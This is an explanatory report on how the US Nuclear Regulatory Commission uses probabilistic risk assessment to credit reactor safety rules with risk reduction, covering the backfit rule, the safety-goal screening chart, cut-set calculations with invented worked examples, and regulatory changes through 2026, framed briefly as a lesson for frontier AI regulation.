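# How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits safety rules with risk reduction, and what frontier AI would need to do the same

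## Reactor accidents, risk models and the NRC's cost-benefit reviews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear power plants and writes the safety rules that their owners must follow. Before it adopts a new rule, its staff normally estimate what the rule will cost and how much harm it will prevent. Reactor rules mostly aim to prevent severe accidents, which most plants will never have, so the staff cannot estimate the benefit from past accidents. They calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists the ways an accident can happen and estimates how often each occurs and how much harm it does. They run the model without the proposed rule and then with it. The calculated reduction in accident frequency or expected harm is the rule's risk credit.

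The practice is about fifty years old, and it bears on what a regulator must know before it can attribute a reduction in rare, catastrophic harm to a rule. Governments that want to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, face the same question. A rule on testing or securing these systems is meant to make a catastrophe less likely, and its supporters will have to show by how much and on what evidence.

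### How a core comes to harm

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in its fuel. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep heating the fuel as they decay. This decay heat starts at several percent of full power and remains dangerous for days, so water has to keep carrying it away. If a pipe breaks or the pumps lose electricity, and nobody restores cooling in time, the water boils off, the fuel overheats, its metal cladding fails, and the fuel can eventually melt.

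Damage to the core hurts people outside the plant only if radioactive material escapes. The reactor sits inside a containment, a sealed structure of steel and concrete that holds in steam and radioactive material. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in 1979, part of a core melted and the containment kept nearly all of the radioactive material inside. At Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan, in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power supply, three cores melted, and the containments leaked. A containment can fail because the pressure inside exceeds its strength or because molten fuel breaches its lining. A broken pipe can also carry radioactive material past the containment.

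Analysts therefore use two separate measures. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Large early release frequency (LERF) is the expected number of large radioactive releases per reactor-year that occur before people nearby can be protected.

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis*, an appendix to the agency's cost-benefit guidelines, reproduces 2016 estimates of both numbers for 61 US reactors. The mean CDF was about 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, and the estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The mean LERF was about 4 in a million. Most, but not all, of the estimates include earthquakes and other external events.

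Nobody can measure a rule's effect by counting reactor accidents, because they are too rare. A fleet of 100 reactors at the mean CDF would have one core damage accident about every 200 years on average. If a rule halved that frequency, the expected number of accidents over thirty years would fall from 0.15 to 0.075, and the chance of having none would rise from about 86 percent to about 93 percent. Thirty years without an accident would be likely with or without the rule. On these estimates, large early releases are more than ten times rarer still. Pooling the records of many plants is of limited help because, as the same appendix notes, vulnerabilities differ a great deal from plant to plant, and owners change their plants in response to what they learn from the models.

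### The three levels of a PRA

Analysts get round this problem by breaking the rare event into parts that happen often enough to observe. The engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave the approach its usual form in 1981, and the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* still begin their primer on PRA with Kaplan and Garrick's three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Together, the answers for each scenario form a triplet of the scenario, its frequency and its harm. A reasonably complete set of triplets represents the whole risk.

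For reactors, analysts divide the work into three levels, each of which takes the accident a stage further.

- Level 1 runs from the initiating event, the disturbance that starts a possible accident, to the onset of core damage. Its main result is the CDF.
- Level 2 follows the damaged core and the containment up to a release into the environment. Its results are the frequencies of different kinds of release, with the amount and timing of the radioactive material in each. Analysts who need only the LERF can stop at a reduced version of this level.
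- Level 3 carries the release beyond the site boundary, and its results are radiation dose to the population, health effects, contaminated land and economic cost.

To get a single figure for risk, analysts multiply the frequency of each accident by its consequences and add up the products, R = Σ PᵢCᵢ, where Pᵢ is the frequency of accident i and Cᵢ is the harm it does. An accident that does one unit of harm every year adds as much to this total as one that does a thousand units once in a thousand years. An NRC staff working group (1994) warned that such totals can mislead for this reason, and preferred to consider frequency and consequence separately.

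### An event tree and two fault trees

Levels 1 and 2 use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works down to the component faults and human errors that could cause it. The NRC's appendix illustrates both with an unnamed initiating event and two systems, A and B. The example below has the same structure, but names the event and systems and uses invented numbers.

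The initiating event is a loss of grid power, which occurs once in twenty years (0.05 per reactor-year). System A is a pair of emergency diesel generators. System B is a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam and can cool the core if the generators fail. The core is damaged only if both systems fail.

| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Outcome | Invented frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
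| Work | Not needed | Core stays cool | about 0.05 |
| Fail | Works | Core stays cool | about 0.00025 |
| Fail | Fails | Core damage | 0.000005 |

The failure probabilities used in the table come from the fault trees. System A fails if both generators fail independently (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025) or if the cooling system they share breaks down (0.0025), which gives about 0.005 in total. System B fails if the pump does not start (0.015) or an operator leaves a valve shut (0.005), which gives about 0.02. Multiplying the values along the bottom branch (0.05 × 0.005 × 0.02) gives one core damage accident per 200,000 reactor-years.

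The example changes if the generators and the pump's controls depend on the same battery, and that battery is dead one time in a thousand. Losing the grid while the battery is dead is then enough to damage the core. This happens 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 times per reactor-year, ten times as often as core damage from everything else in the example combined. An analyst who multiplied the two systems' failure rates as if they were independent would miss this shared cause. PRA software therefore links the fault trees to the event tree and searches them jointly for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident.

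A real model has many initiating events and far larger trees, but engineers calculate its numbers in the same way. They have no long record of core damage accidents, but they do have long records of grid failures, generators that did not start and valves left in the wrong position. The NRC maintains its own models for all US plants, called the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk models, which use a standard set of event trees and standard data on initiating events, equipment and human performance. Their fault trees are generally less detailed than those in the plant owners' models. They are useful because they give the staff a view of a plant that does not depend on its owner. Expert teams that reviewed two of them in 2009 judged them suitable for checking and questioning the owners' work.

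In its appendix, the NRC directs analysts not to credit a system in the event tree if they have no reliability data for it. The system may work well, but without evidence of how often it fails, analysts have no failure probability to multiply in the model.

A risk model also covers only the accidents its builders include. Most reactor PRAs cover the core but not the pools where plants store spent fuel. Some consider only a reactor at power, although accidents can also begin during a shutdown, and many treat earthquakes and floods less rigorously than equipment failures. To evaluate a proposed rule, an analyst needs to find or build a model that includes the accidents the rule is meant to prevent.

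### From the Reactor Safety Study to the 1995 policy

The NRC's traditional approach, which it calls deterministic, is to choose a set of challenges that a plant must withstand and decide how the plant should respond to each one. Before 1979 the agency used probabilities only in special areas of licensing, such as estimating the chance that an aircraft, a tornado or a flood would strike a site.

The NRC completed its first PRA of nuclear power plants, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), in October 1975, within a year of the agency's creation. Critics soon attacked the study's treatment of uncertainty, but its method stayed in use, and the accident at Three Mile Island gave it a much larger role. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) notes that both major investigations of the accident, the Kemeny and Rogovin studies, recommended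 wider use of PRA. In the 1980s, the staff relied on PRA to write rules on reactors that fail to shut down when they should and on station blackouts, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power.

In November 1988 the NRC asked every plant owner to examine its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and in 1991 it extended the request to earthquakes, fires and other hazards. The owners produced 74 PRAs covering 106 plants. The NRC also sponsored a more detailed study of five plants, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), published in 1990. The study improved the agency's methods for analyzing how a containment behaves after the core begins to melt, which is the central part of Level 2. It also became a main source for the 1997 handbook on how staff should quantify a rule's benefits.

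In July 1991 the NRC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, complained that the staff used PRA inconsistently. The agency set up the working group that reported in 1994 and asked for common guidance, better training and more people who knew statistics. In April 1995 the Commission concluded that the results of the plant examinations were not a complete basis for regulatory decisions, and it urged the industry to standardize its methods and assumptions.

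The Commission settled its official position in a policy statement of August 1995. It wanted more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, but as a complement to the deterministic approach and to defense in depth, the practice of stacking several independent protections. It wanted the analyses to be realistic and their supporting data open to the public. It also wanted PRA used both to remove needless conservatism from old rules and to support new ones. One commenter on the draft had seen a bias toward deregulation, and another had feared an extra layer of regulation. A third, who supported PRA, argued that uncertainties should not prevent or delay its use. The Commission replied that every regulatory approach has uncertainties, and that they come from gaps in knowledge that "are not created by PRA, but are often exposed by it". That is a fair point against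 anyone who prefers engineering judgment because it looks firmer, though it does not make any particular PRA estimate reliable.

The statement was still unchanged in 2021, when the NRC Office of the Inspector General published *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement*, but the role of PRA has grown. In March 2026, the NRC approved a licensing framework for new reactors. The lawyer Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that this framework makes PRA central to safety classification and emergency planning, while the older frameworks treat it largely as a complement.

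### What a regulatory analysis is

A regulatory analysis is the NRC's formal study of whether a proposed requirement is worth its cost. It estimates the benefits and costs, in numbers as far as possible. NRC policy calls for one whenever a rule, order or piece of guidance is likely to affect the industry's resources, though managers can waive the analysis, for instance in an emergency.

The NRC's guidelines divide the analysis into six parts. The staff state the problem and the objective, set out the alternatives (including doing nothing), and estimate the costs and benefits of the serious ones, with their uncertainties. They then present the results, explain their choice and propose a schedule. Many analyses take about 300 hours of work, and the largest take a year or more. Under the guidelines, the staff may not use the process for "after-the-fact rationalizations" of decisions, and an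 outside reader should be able to reproduce the results.

The NRC began making cost-benefit analyses voluntarily in 1976 and called them value-impact analyses until 1983. In 1981 President Reagan ordered executive agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. The order did not bind the NRC, an independent agency, but the Commission chose to follow its spirit and issued the first edition of its guidelines in January 1983. It also chose to follow the spirit of President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, which replaced Reagan's order in 1993.

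That independence has since narrowed. A February 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) extended White House review under Executive Order 12866 to most independent agencies. According to WBHM's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety*, the commissioners now vote on rules in closed session and then send them to the White House, which has up to 90 days to review and change them. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* web page, last reviewed in March 2026, still describes the agency's compliance with parts of the 1993 order as voluntary. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor regulations in July 2026.

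NRC staff use PRA at two points in a regulatory analysis. The frequencies from Levels 1 and 2 help them judge whether a proposed reactor rule would improve safety enough to justify a full cost-benefit analysis. If it would, they use Level 3 to estimate the radiation dose and economic damage the rule would avert, convert the dose into dollars, and compare the total with the rule's cost. Under the guidelines, proposals that cannot readily be quantified this way must rest on engineering judgment. Either way, the staff normally bear the burden of proof when the NRC wants to impose a new safety improvement on plants it has already approved.

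## When a rule must show a substantial safety gain

The NRC staff's burden of proof comes from the backfit rule, section 50.109 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A backfit is a new or changed requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already approved. It may concern equipment, design, procedures or how the owner organizes its employees, and may come from a new rule or from the NRC staff's new interpretation of an old one.

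Unless an exception applies, the NRC can impose a backfit only if it finds that the change would bring a substantial increase in the overall protection of public health and safety or of the common defense and security. It must also find that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at the affected plants. In its guidelines, the NRC calls this a more difficult standard than an ordinary cost-benefit test. As an invented example, suppose a $20,000 valve would lower core damage frequency (CDF) by one in a million per reactor-year and avert harm worth $50,000. The benefit exceeds the cost, but the safety gain is small, so the staff would normally have to drop the proposal.

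The Commission has defined "substantial" only in words. In the 2004 edition of the guidelines, the NRC defines it as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree". In the same passage, the NRC cautions against using the standard to reject worthwhile improvements whose costs are justified. It also allows qualitative arguments, for example that a rule would bring US plants into line with international standards.

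A backfit analysis has to cover nine listed matters. A rule gets credit for reducing risk under one of them, the change in risk to the public from an accidental release. Others include workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of shutting the plant to do the work, and the chance that added complexity will itself affect safety. If a backfit also saves the owner money, for instance by preventing outages, the staff subtract the saving from the cost and do not count it as a safety gain. The NRC's *Special Circumstances and Relationship to Other Procedural Requirements*, an appendix to the guidelines, requires a separate justification for any unrelated backfit in a rule that bundles several requirements, because the net benefit of one requirement could hide another that is not worth its cost.

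### Where cost does not count

Section 50.109(a)(4) exempts a change from backfit analysis if it is necessary to bring a plant into compliance with its license, NRC rules and orders, or the owner's written commitments. It also exempts a change if it is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or if the Commission is defining or redefining what level of protection is adequate. The staff explain in a documented evaluation why an exception applies, and they do not consider cost in deciding that it does. They may consider cost only when choosing among several ways to reach the required level of protection.

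These exceptions owe much of their present form to a lawsuit. The NRC adopted an earlier version of the backfit rule in 1985, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged it. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit held that the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection, and that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The Act also lets the NRC require more safety than that, and the NRC may weigh cost when it does so. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it was so ambiguous that the NRC could have let cost influence both kinds of decision. The agency issued a revised rule with the adequate-protection exceptions in 1988, and the same court upheld it in 1989.

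A calculated risk reduction is therefore legally required only for safety beyond adequate protection, and no number marks where that begins. The guidelines describe adequate protection in terms of the level of risk above which the NRC would not allow a plant to keep operating. The agency presumes that a plant that follows its rules is adequately safe, and uses judgment to decide when new information calls for more. That judgment can matter more to a proposal than anything in the risk model, because it determines whether the staff have to show a substantial safety gain. In 2013, after the Fukushima accident, the Commission decided that the economic consequences of a release do not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection. Avoiding land contamination can therefore count as a benefit of a rule, but it does not exempt the rule from having to show a substantial safety gain.

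### The safety goals of 1986

In an August 1986 policy statement, the Commission set two qualitative goals to define how safe is safe enough. People should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from nuclear plants. The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

Two numerical objectives accompany these goals. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. NRC staff usually translate these percentages into annual risks of about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for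 fatal cancer.

Checking a plant against these objectives requires a Level 3 analysis, so the staff use a simpler benchmark for screening, a mean CDF of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. They consider it an acceptable substitute for the cancer objective, although the Commission has never approved it as a safety goal.

The safety goals describe a lower level of risk than adequate protection does. If a plant's risk is above the adequate-protection level, the NRC must act regardless of cost. If the risk meets the safety goals, NRC policy is generally not to add requirements for the whole class of plants, even requirements that would pass a cost-benefit test. Backfits that need a risk credit are mostly meant for plants between these two levels. The goals are not binding, and the Commission can approve an improvement that does not strictly follow them. In 1990 it told the staff to apply the goals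 to plants in general and not to individual licensing decisions.

### The screening chart

The staff apply the goals through a chart in the guidelines. They first calculate how far the proposed requirement would lower the mean CDF for the class of plants it affects, using methods explained in the next section. They then estimate the probability that, if core damage occurs, the containment fails early or the release bypasses it. The US fleet has two types of reactor. "Early" normally means up to a few minutes after molten fuel breaches the reactor vessel in a pressurized-water reactor, and up to two hours after in a boiling-water reactor. Analysts may extend the period to four hours to allow time for emergency measures.

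| Reduction in CDF per reactor-year | Early containment failure less likely than 1 in 10 | Early containment failure more likely than 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Proceed to cost-benefit analysis | Proceed to cost-benefit analysis, as a priority |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Managers decide whether to proceed | Proceed to cost-benefit analysis |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | No action, unless an office director decides that the criteria do not apply | Managers decide whether to proceed |

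If a proposal falls in the priority box, the staff must also determine whether the problem concerns adequate protection or compliance, in which case the exceptions apply.

The ranges printed in the chart's boxes correspond to the values on its two axes multiplied together, the reduction in CDF and the chance of early containment failure. The product is roughly the reduction in the frequency of accidents that release radioactive material early, which is why a rule that reduces CDF by a smaller amount can go forward at plants with weaker containments.

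A short table that accompanies the chart does not take the containment into account. Under the table, every reduction of more than 1 in 10,000 gets priority, and a division director decides what to do with proposals between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in 100,000, the staff stop unless an office director finds a strong engineering or qualitative reason to continue. The main text falls between the chart and the table. Under it, small reductions should get further consideration where early containment failure or bypass is possible.

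The usual minimum of 1 in 100,000 is a tenth of the CDF benchmark. The staff set it that low so that gaps in the models and data, or differences between plants, would not lead them to screen out problems that deserve attention. When a proposal passes this screening, the analyst may presume that a substantial increase in protection is achievable and go on to compare benefits with costs. If the benefits do not exceed the costs, the work stops unless there is a qualitative case for continuing.

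The 2004 edition describes the screening criteria as the way to assess the backfit rule's "substantial increase" test. In the newer Revision 5, the NRC adds that a backfit analysis does not rely on them alone. A good score on the chart therefore strongly supports a backfit, but is not enough on its own to meet the legal test.

### How much risk there is to remove

The chart's thresholds are high compared with the risk of actual plants. The 61 reactors with 2016 estimates had a mean and median CDF of about 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A rule that eliminated core damage at an average reactor in this group would reduce CDF by about 5 in 100,000, which is in the middle band. Even at the reactor with the highest estimate, about 1 in 10,000, the reduction would only reach the edge of the top band. The lowest estimate was about 4 in a million, so eliminating core damage at that reactor would still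 miss the usual minimum.

A rule would have to remove a fifth of the average reactor's core damage risk to lower its CDF by 1 in 100,000, but real rules deal with only a few kinds of accident.

Which column applies then depends on the strength of the containment. The large early release frequency (LERF) divided by the CDF is a rough estimate of how often core damage would lead to a large early release. For the 61 reactors, the mean LERF of about 4 in a million is 8 percent of the mean CDF, just under the dividing line of 10 percent. The LERF estimates vary far more than those for CDF, from about 8 in 100 million to 3 in 100,000, with a median of about 3 in a million.

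Revision 5 also gives averages by containment type for accidents that begin inside the plant. The last two columns below are calculated from those averages.

| Reactor and containment type | CDF per million reactor-years | LERF per million reactor-years | LERF as share of CDF | Result if a rule removed all of this CDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized-water, dry, ambient pressure | 39 | 4.1 | 11% | Proceed |
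| Pressurized-water, dry, subatmospheric | 21 | 1.4 | 7% | Managers decide |
| Pressurized-water, ice condenser | 39 | 4.3 | 11% | Proceed |
| Boiling-water, Mark I | 23 | 5.3 | 23% | Proceed |
| Boiling-water, Mark II | 30 | 0.56 | 2% | Managers decide |
| Boiling-water, Mark III (one plant) | 2.9 | 0.11 | 4% | No action |

These shares are only a guide. An analyst would need the probability of containment failure for the accidents the rule addresses, and that probability may be much higher or lower than the plant's average. The NRC now uses LERF in place of the older containment measure, according to its appendix on severe accidents, but the chart in the main text still uses the older one.

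Counting earthquakes, fires and floods could raise total CDF into the top band. In license-renewal studies for 82 reactors, total CDF was 1.2 to 12 times the CDF from internal events, with an average of 3.2. Multiplying the 39 per million in the table by 3.2 gives about 125 per million, which is in the top band. The calculation is crude, since the plants with the largest multipliers may be those with the lowest internal risk, and it does not agree well with the lower total for the 61 reactors. Most of those 61 estimates include external events, but their scope varies, some date from as early as 2002, and the source documents typically give no uncertainty ranges. A rule might therefore reach the top band at some plants, but only by eliminating most causes of core damage together, which no ordinary safety rule does.

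Almost no rule for new reactors could pass the screen. The AP1000, a recent pressurized-water design, has an estimated CDF of 2.4 in 10 million per reactor-year from internal events at full power. The figure for the ESBWR, a boiling-water design, is 1.7 in 100 million. Even a rule that eliminated all of this risk would not reach the bottom band. The NRC intends this result, since the screen exists to stop it from adding requirements where little risk remains. But if a model omits a kind of accident, its CDF estimate will be too low, and a rule against that accident will earn no credit until someone adds the accident to the model.

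### Proposals that do not fit the chart

Some rules may protect many people without reducing the CDF, such as a rule requiring a filter that traps radioactive material after the core has melted. The staff have to judge such measures case by case. The NRC faced this problem with filtered vents after Fukushima.

The criteria also fit poorly for accidents in spent fuel pools, rules on workers' fitness for duty, and containment failures that occur after the period the chart covers but before emergency measures take effect. In such cases, the analyst may argue that the criteria do not apply, and managers decide whether to pursue the matter. If the data are inadequate for a calculation, the guidelines call for a qualitative analysis that relates the proposal to core damage frequency as far as possible and identifies the data a calculation would need.

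The chart uses averages for a class of plants, so it can miss a single plant with unusually high risk. Analysts who find such a plant are supposed to flag it for a possible backfit of its own. A backfit for one plant must still meet the test in section 50.109, but it does not have to go through the safety goal screening.

### Relaxing a rule

The NRC does not have to show a substantial safety gain when it relaxes a rule and lets owners keep following the old requirement. Such a relaxation is not a backfit, so neither section 50.109 nor the screening chart applies. The staff must find that the public would still have adequate protection and that the savings are large enough to justify the change. They calculate the savings as if every owner will adopt the relaxed requirement. A mandatory relaxation does fall under the backfit rule.

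Plant owners can also ask to change their own licenses. Regulatory Guide 1.174, last revised in 2018, allows some of these changes to increase risk. The NRC generally treats an increase in CDF of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year as very small. It will consider increases between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total CDF is below 1 in 10,000, and it does not normally accept larger increases. Each of these limits is ten times lower for LERF. The owner must also preserve defense in depth and safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change.

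The largest risk increase the guide normally permits is therefore the same size as the smallest reduction that normally gets a new requirement through the screen. This is partly reasonable because a change too small to justify a new burden may also be too small to justify refusing an owner's request. But small increases at a plant can add up, while small improvements proposed separately may each fail the screen. The NRC tries to limit this imbalance by having owners track the cumulative effect of their changes and by telling staff to consider related safety issues together.

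A proposal of July 2026 would let owners approve some of these increases themselves. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations already allows them to make certain changes without prior NRC approval. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, describes the new numerical limits. A change could raise CDF by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year and LERF by less than 5 in 100 million, if the plant's total CDF stayed below 1 in 10,000 and its total LERF below 1 in 100,000. Twenty changes just under the CDF limit would add about 1 in 100,000, as much as a new rule normally has to remove. The committee supported the approach but found little guidance on how owners should judge whether safety margins and defense in depth remain acceptable. NRC staff now check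 those judgments, and the committee advised them to concentrate their early audits on them.

### The law in December 2026

The July proposal is part of a much larger revision. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and guidance. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a web page last updated in March 2026, the order gave the agency nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months to finish them. The second deadline fell on November 23, 2026. The order also calls for stringent thresholds on when the NRC may demand design changes after construction has begun, a subject close to that of the backfit rule.

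The Commission approved Part 53, a licensing framework for new reactors, in March 2026. Campbell explains that applicants under Part 53 propose their own risk measures and performance objectives. This matters for risk credit because the screening chart depends on core damage, which fits poorly with designs such as reactors whose fuel is already liquid. But Part 53 is voluntary and does not replace the backfit test for plants licensed under the older regulations.

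Two later final rules also deal with other matters. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that an October 2026 rule lets applicants reuse test data from the Departments of Energy and War. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the agency as saying that the rule does not change any underlying requirement. A second rule, published on November 3, speeds up contested licensing hearings, and Campbell describes changes to deadlines, disclosure and appeals.

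The July proposal is the most likely place for a change to the backfit test, because it would amend Part 50, which contains section 50.109. In July the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told POWER that he expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examined five topics in the package, and backfitting was not among them. So no change to the substantial-increase test or the screening chart has been confirmed, but the revision is moving fast enough that the text of section 50.109 could still change.

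Under another part of the proposal, applicants would generally not have to evaluate initiating events that occur less than once in a million reactor-years, with an allowance for uncertainty. Preventing any one such event could lower the CDF by no more than 1 in a million, so the reduction would fall below the bottom of the screening chart anyway. Many such events could still add up to a meaningful risk, but a regulator can see the total only if someone models them.

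The status of the screening guidance is also uncertain. Revision 5 is labeled "Final Report" on its cover, but its completion and publication dates are blank, and its appendices on severe accidents and special circumstances still have draft line numbers. The last edition with a publication date is Revision 4, from September 2004, which also has a safety goal screening chart. Revision 5 is good evidence of how NRC staff approach the calculation, but anyone who needs the guidance formally in force would have to confirm its status with the agency.

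## Estimating how much a rule lowers accident frequency

To use the screening chart, NRC staff need to estimate how much a proposed rule would lower core damage frequency (CDF). They calculate CDF without the rule (the base case) and with it (the adjusted case), and the difference is the rule's risk credit.

### The cut-set formula

Analysts first find the model parameters that the rule affects, such as the probability that a generator fails to start, and estimate their values before and after the rule takes effect. They then put both sets of values into the model's minimal cut sets and add up the differences over all the accident sequences. An accident sequence is one path through an event tree, and several cut sets can lead to it.

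The frequency of a cut set is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probabilities of the other failures in it. In its appendix on severe accidents, the NRC writes the frequency of an accident sequence as the sum of its cut sets:

Fᵢⱼ = Σₖ Mᵢⱼₖ

Here j is the initiating event, i is the accident sequence, and k numbers the cut sets. Mᵢⱼₖ is the frequency of cut set k for sequence i when event j starts it. Fᵢⱼ is the total frequency of that sequence, and Σₖ means "add up over every k". The change in the sequence's frequency is then:

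ΔFᵢⱼ = (Fᵢⱼ)base − (Fᵢⱼ)adjusted = Σₖ [(Mᵢⱼₖ)base − (Mᵢⱼₖ)adjusted]

The formula comes from the NRC's 1997 handbook, which also writes out the final sum over all sequences and initiating events:

ΔF = Σᵢ Σⱼ ΔFᵢⱼ

If the sequences all end in core damage, ΔF is the reduction in CDF. A negative ΔF means the rule would make accidents more frequent. A cut set that contains no affected parameter has the same frequency with and without the rule, so it cancels out, and errors in it do not change the credit.

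### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A plant loses grid power an average of 0.04 times a year, or once every 25 years. Each time, its backup power fails with probability 0.01. If the backup fails, the probability that operators don't restore power in time to prevent core damage is 0.1. A proposed rule would require better maintenance of the backup generators and a faster procedure for restoring power.

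| Parameter | Base case | Adjusted case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power, per reactor-year | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Probability that backup power fails | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Probability that power is not restored in time | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| CDF per reactor-year (the product) | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |

The rule lowers CDF by 0.00003 per reactor-year, or 3 in 100,000, which falls in the middle band of the screening chart.

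Either half of the rule would halve the CDF if the NRC adopted it alone, for a credit of 0.00002. The credit for both together is 0.00003, not 0.00004, because whichever comes second has less risk left to remove. Analysts therefore cannot add up the credits of rules evaluated separately if those rules deal with the same accidents.

Each step of the calculation depends on a causal claim.

| Step | Causal claim in the example |
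|---|---|
| Find the affected parameters | The rule affects accidents only through backup power failures and the time it takes to restore power. |
| Estimate base-case values | Without the rule, these failures would continue at the estimated rates. |
| Estimate adjusted-case values | Owners would follow the rule, and following it would halve both probabilities. |
| Put the values into the cut sets | The three failures together damage the core, and none of them makes another more likely except in ways the model includes. |
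| Add up the differences | The model contains every accident sequence the rule affects, including any it makes more frequent. |

### Where the values come from

The affected parameters are easiest to find when an existing PRA contains them. For example, every reactor PRA includes accidents in which the plant loses its emergency alternating-current power, so an analyst studying a rule on generators can take the parameters from those cut sets. If no model fits, analysts can extend one or combine several. The largest such efforts have taken years.

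Base-case values usually come from records of how often equipment has failed, but no such records exist for plants operating under a rule that is not yet in place. The NRC acknowledges that existing data typically cover the base case, "leaving only engineering judgment for arriving at adjusted-case values". In the example, thousands of generator tests might support the 0.01, while the 0.005 might be the opinion of a few engineers. The credit depends on both numbers, so good failure data alone cannot make it reliable.

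The NRC recommends asking several experts and comparing their answers with values typical of other PRAs. In the 1997 handbook, it suggests a formal procedure such as the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. If analysts cannot identify the affected parameters, they may ask experts to estimate the percentage change in total CDF directly, but the NRC warns that this can be inaccurate.

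The handbook also recommends an error factor of at least five on the estimated reduction, and some later analyses used ten or more. A factor of five turns the example's 0.00003 into a range from 0.000006 to 0.00015. The low end is below the chart's usual minimum of 0.00001. The high end exceeds the whole base-case CDF, so it could be right only if the base case were also far too low. Such a range does not cover the possibility that the model is wrong.

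If a rule would remove too little risk even if it worked perfectly, analysts don't need to estimate how effective it would be. For example, the NRC's appendix reproduces an estimated CDF for the Salem plant in New Jersey of 48 per million reactor-years, of which loss of grid power contributed 8.1. A rule that prevented every accident caused by loss of grid power would have lowered the CDF by less than 1 per 100,000 reactor-years. The largest contributor, at 18 per million, was loss of ventilation in the control area. These figures leave out earthquakes and accidents during shutdown.

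Another option is a break-even analysis, which calculates how much a rule must reduce risk for its benefits to equal its costs. The NRC describes a 1992 case involving industrial gauges that contain a radioactive source. Some have an air gap in which a worker can receive a dose, and the staff had too little data to estimate how much exposure a proposed rule would prevent. They assumed an exposure of 2.6 rem a year at each gauge and calculated that the rule would be worth its cost if it prevented incidents at 133 gauges, about 4 percent of the roughly 3,000 in use. The staff thought the NRC could easily achieve that and recommended the rule.

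The weak point is that the 133 gauges, which are 4 percent of all gauges, would account for 4 percent of incidents only if every gauge would expose a worker each year without the rule. If only 200 gauges would do so, the rule would have to prevent two-thirds of the incidents.

### Generators that fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail for the same reason. Suppose the backup power in the example comes from two generators, either of which can supply the plant alone. The table shows two invented cases in which the probability that both fail is 0.01. In the second case, the generators share a fuel tank, so contaminated fuel can stop both.

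| | Separate fuel tanks | Shared fuel tank |
|---|---|---|
| Each generator fails on its own | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Both fail on their own | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Contaminated fuel stops both | 0 | 0.0075 |
| Total probability that backup power fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total after maintenance cuts each generator's own failures by 30 percent | 0.0049 | 0.0087 |
| Reduction in CDF from the maintenance alone | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |

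The base-case CDF is 0.00004 in both columns, so it doesn't show that the generators share a tank. But with a shared tank, the same maintenance earns only a quarter of the credit, which is below the chart's usual minimum. Adding a third generator would cut the probability of losing backup power from 0.01 to 0.001 with separate tanks, but only to about 0.0076 if all three shared a tank.

An analyst might also leave the shared tank out of the model. The calculated probability that backup power fails would then be 0.0025, and the calculated CDF would be 0.00001 instead of the true 0.00004. A rule requiring separate tanks would lower the true CDF by 0.00003 but would receive no credit, because no cut set in the model contains the tank.

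Engineers can include a known shared part in both generators' fault trees. Other shared causes, such as a manufacturing defect or a mistake that a mechanic repeats on both machines, are harder to list one by one. Analysts often account for these with a beta factor, the fraction of one generator's failures that also disable the other. In the example it would be 0.0075 out of 0.0575, or about 13 percent. Analysts have less data on this fraction than on ordinary failures, because generators seldom fail together.

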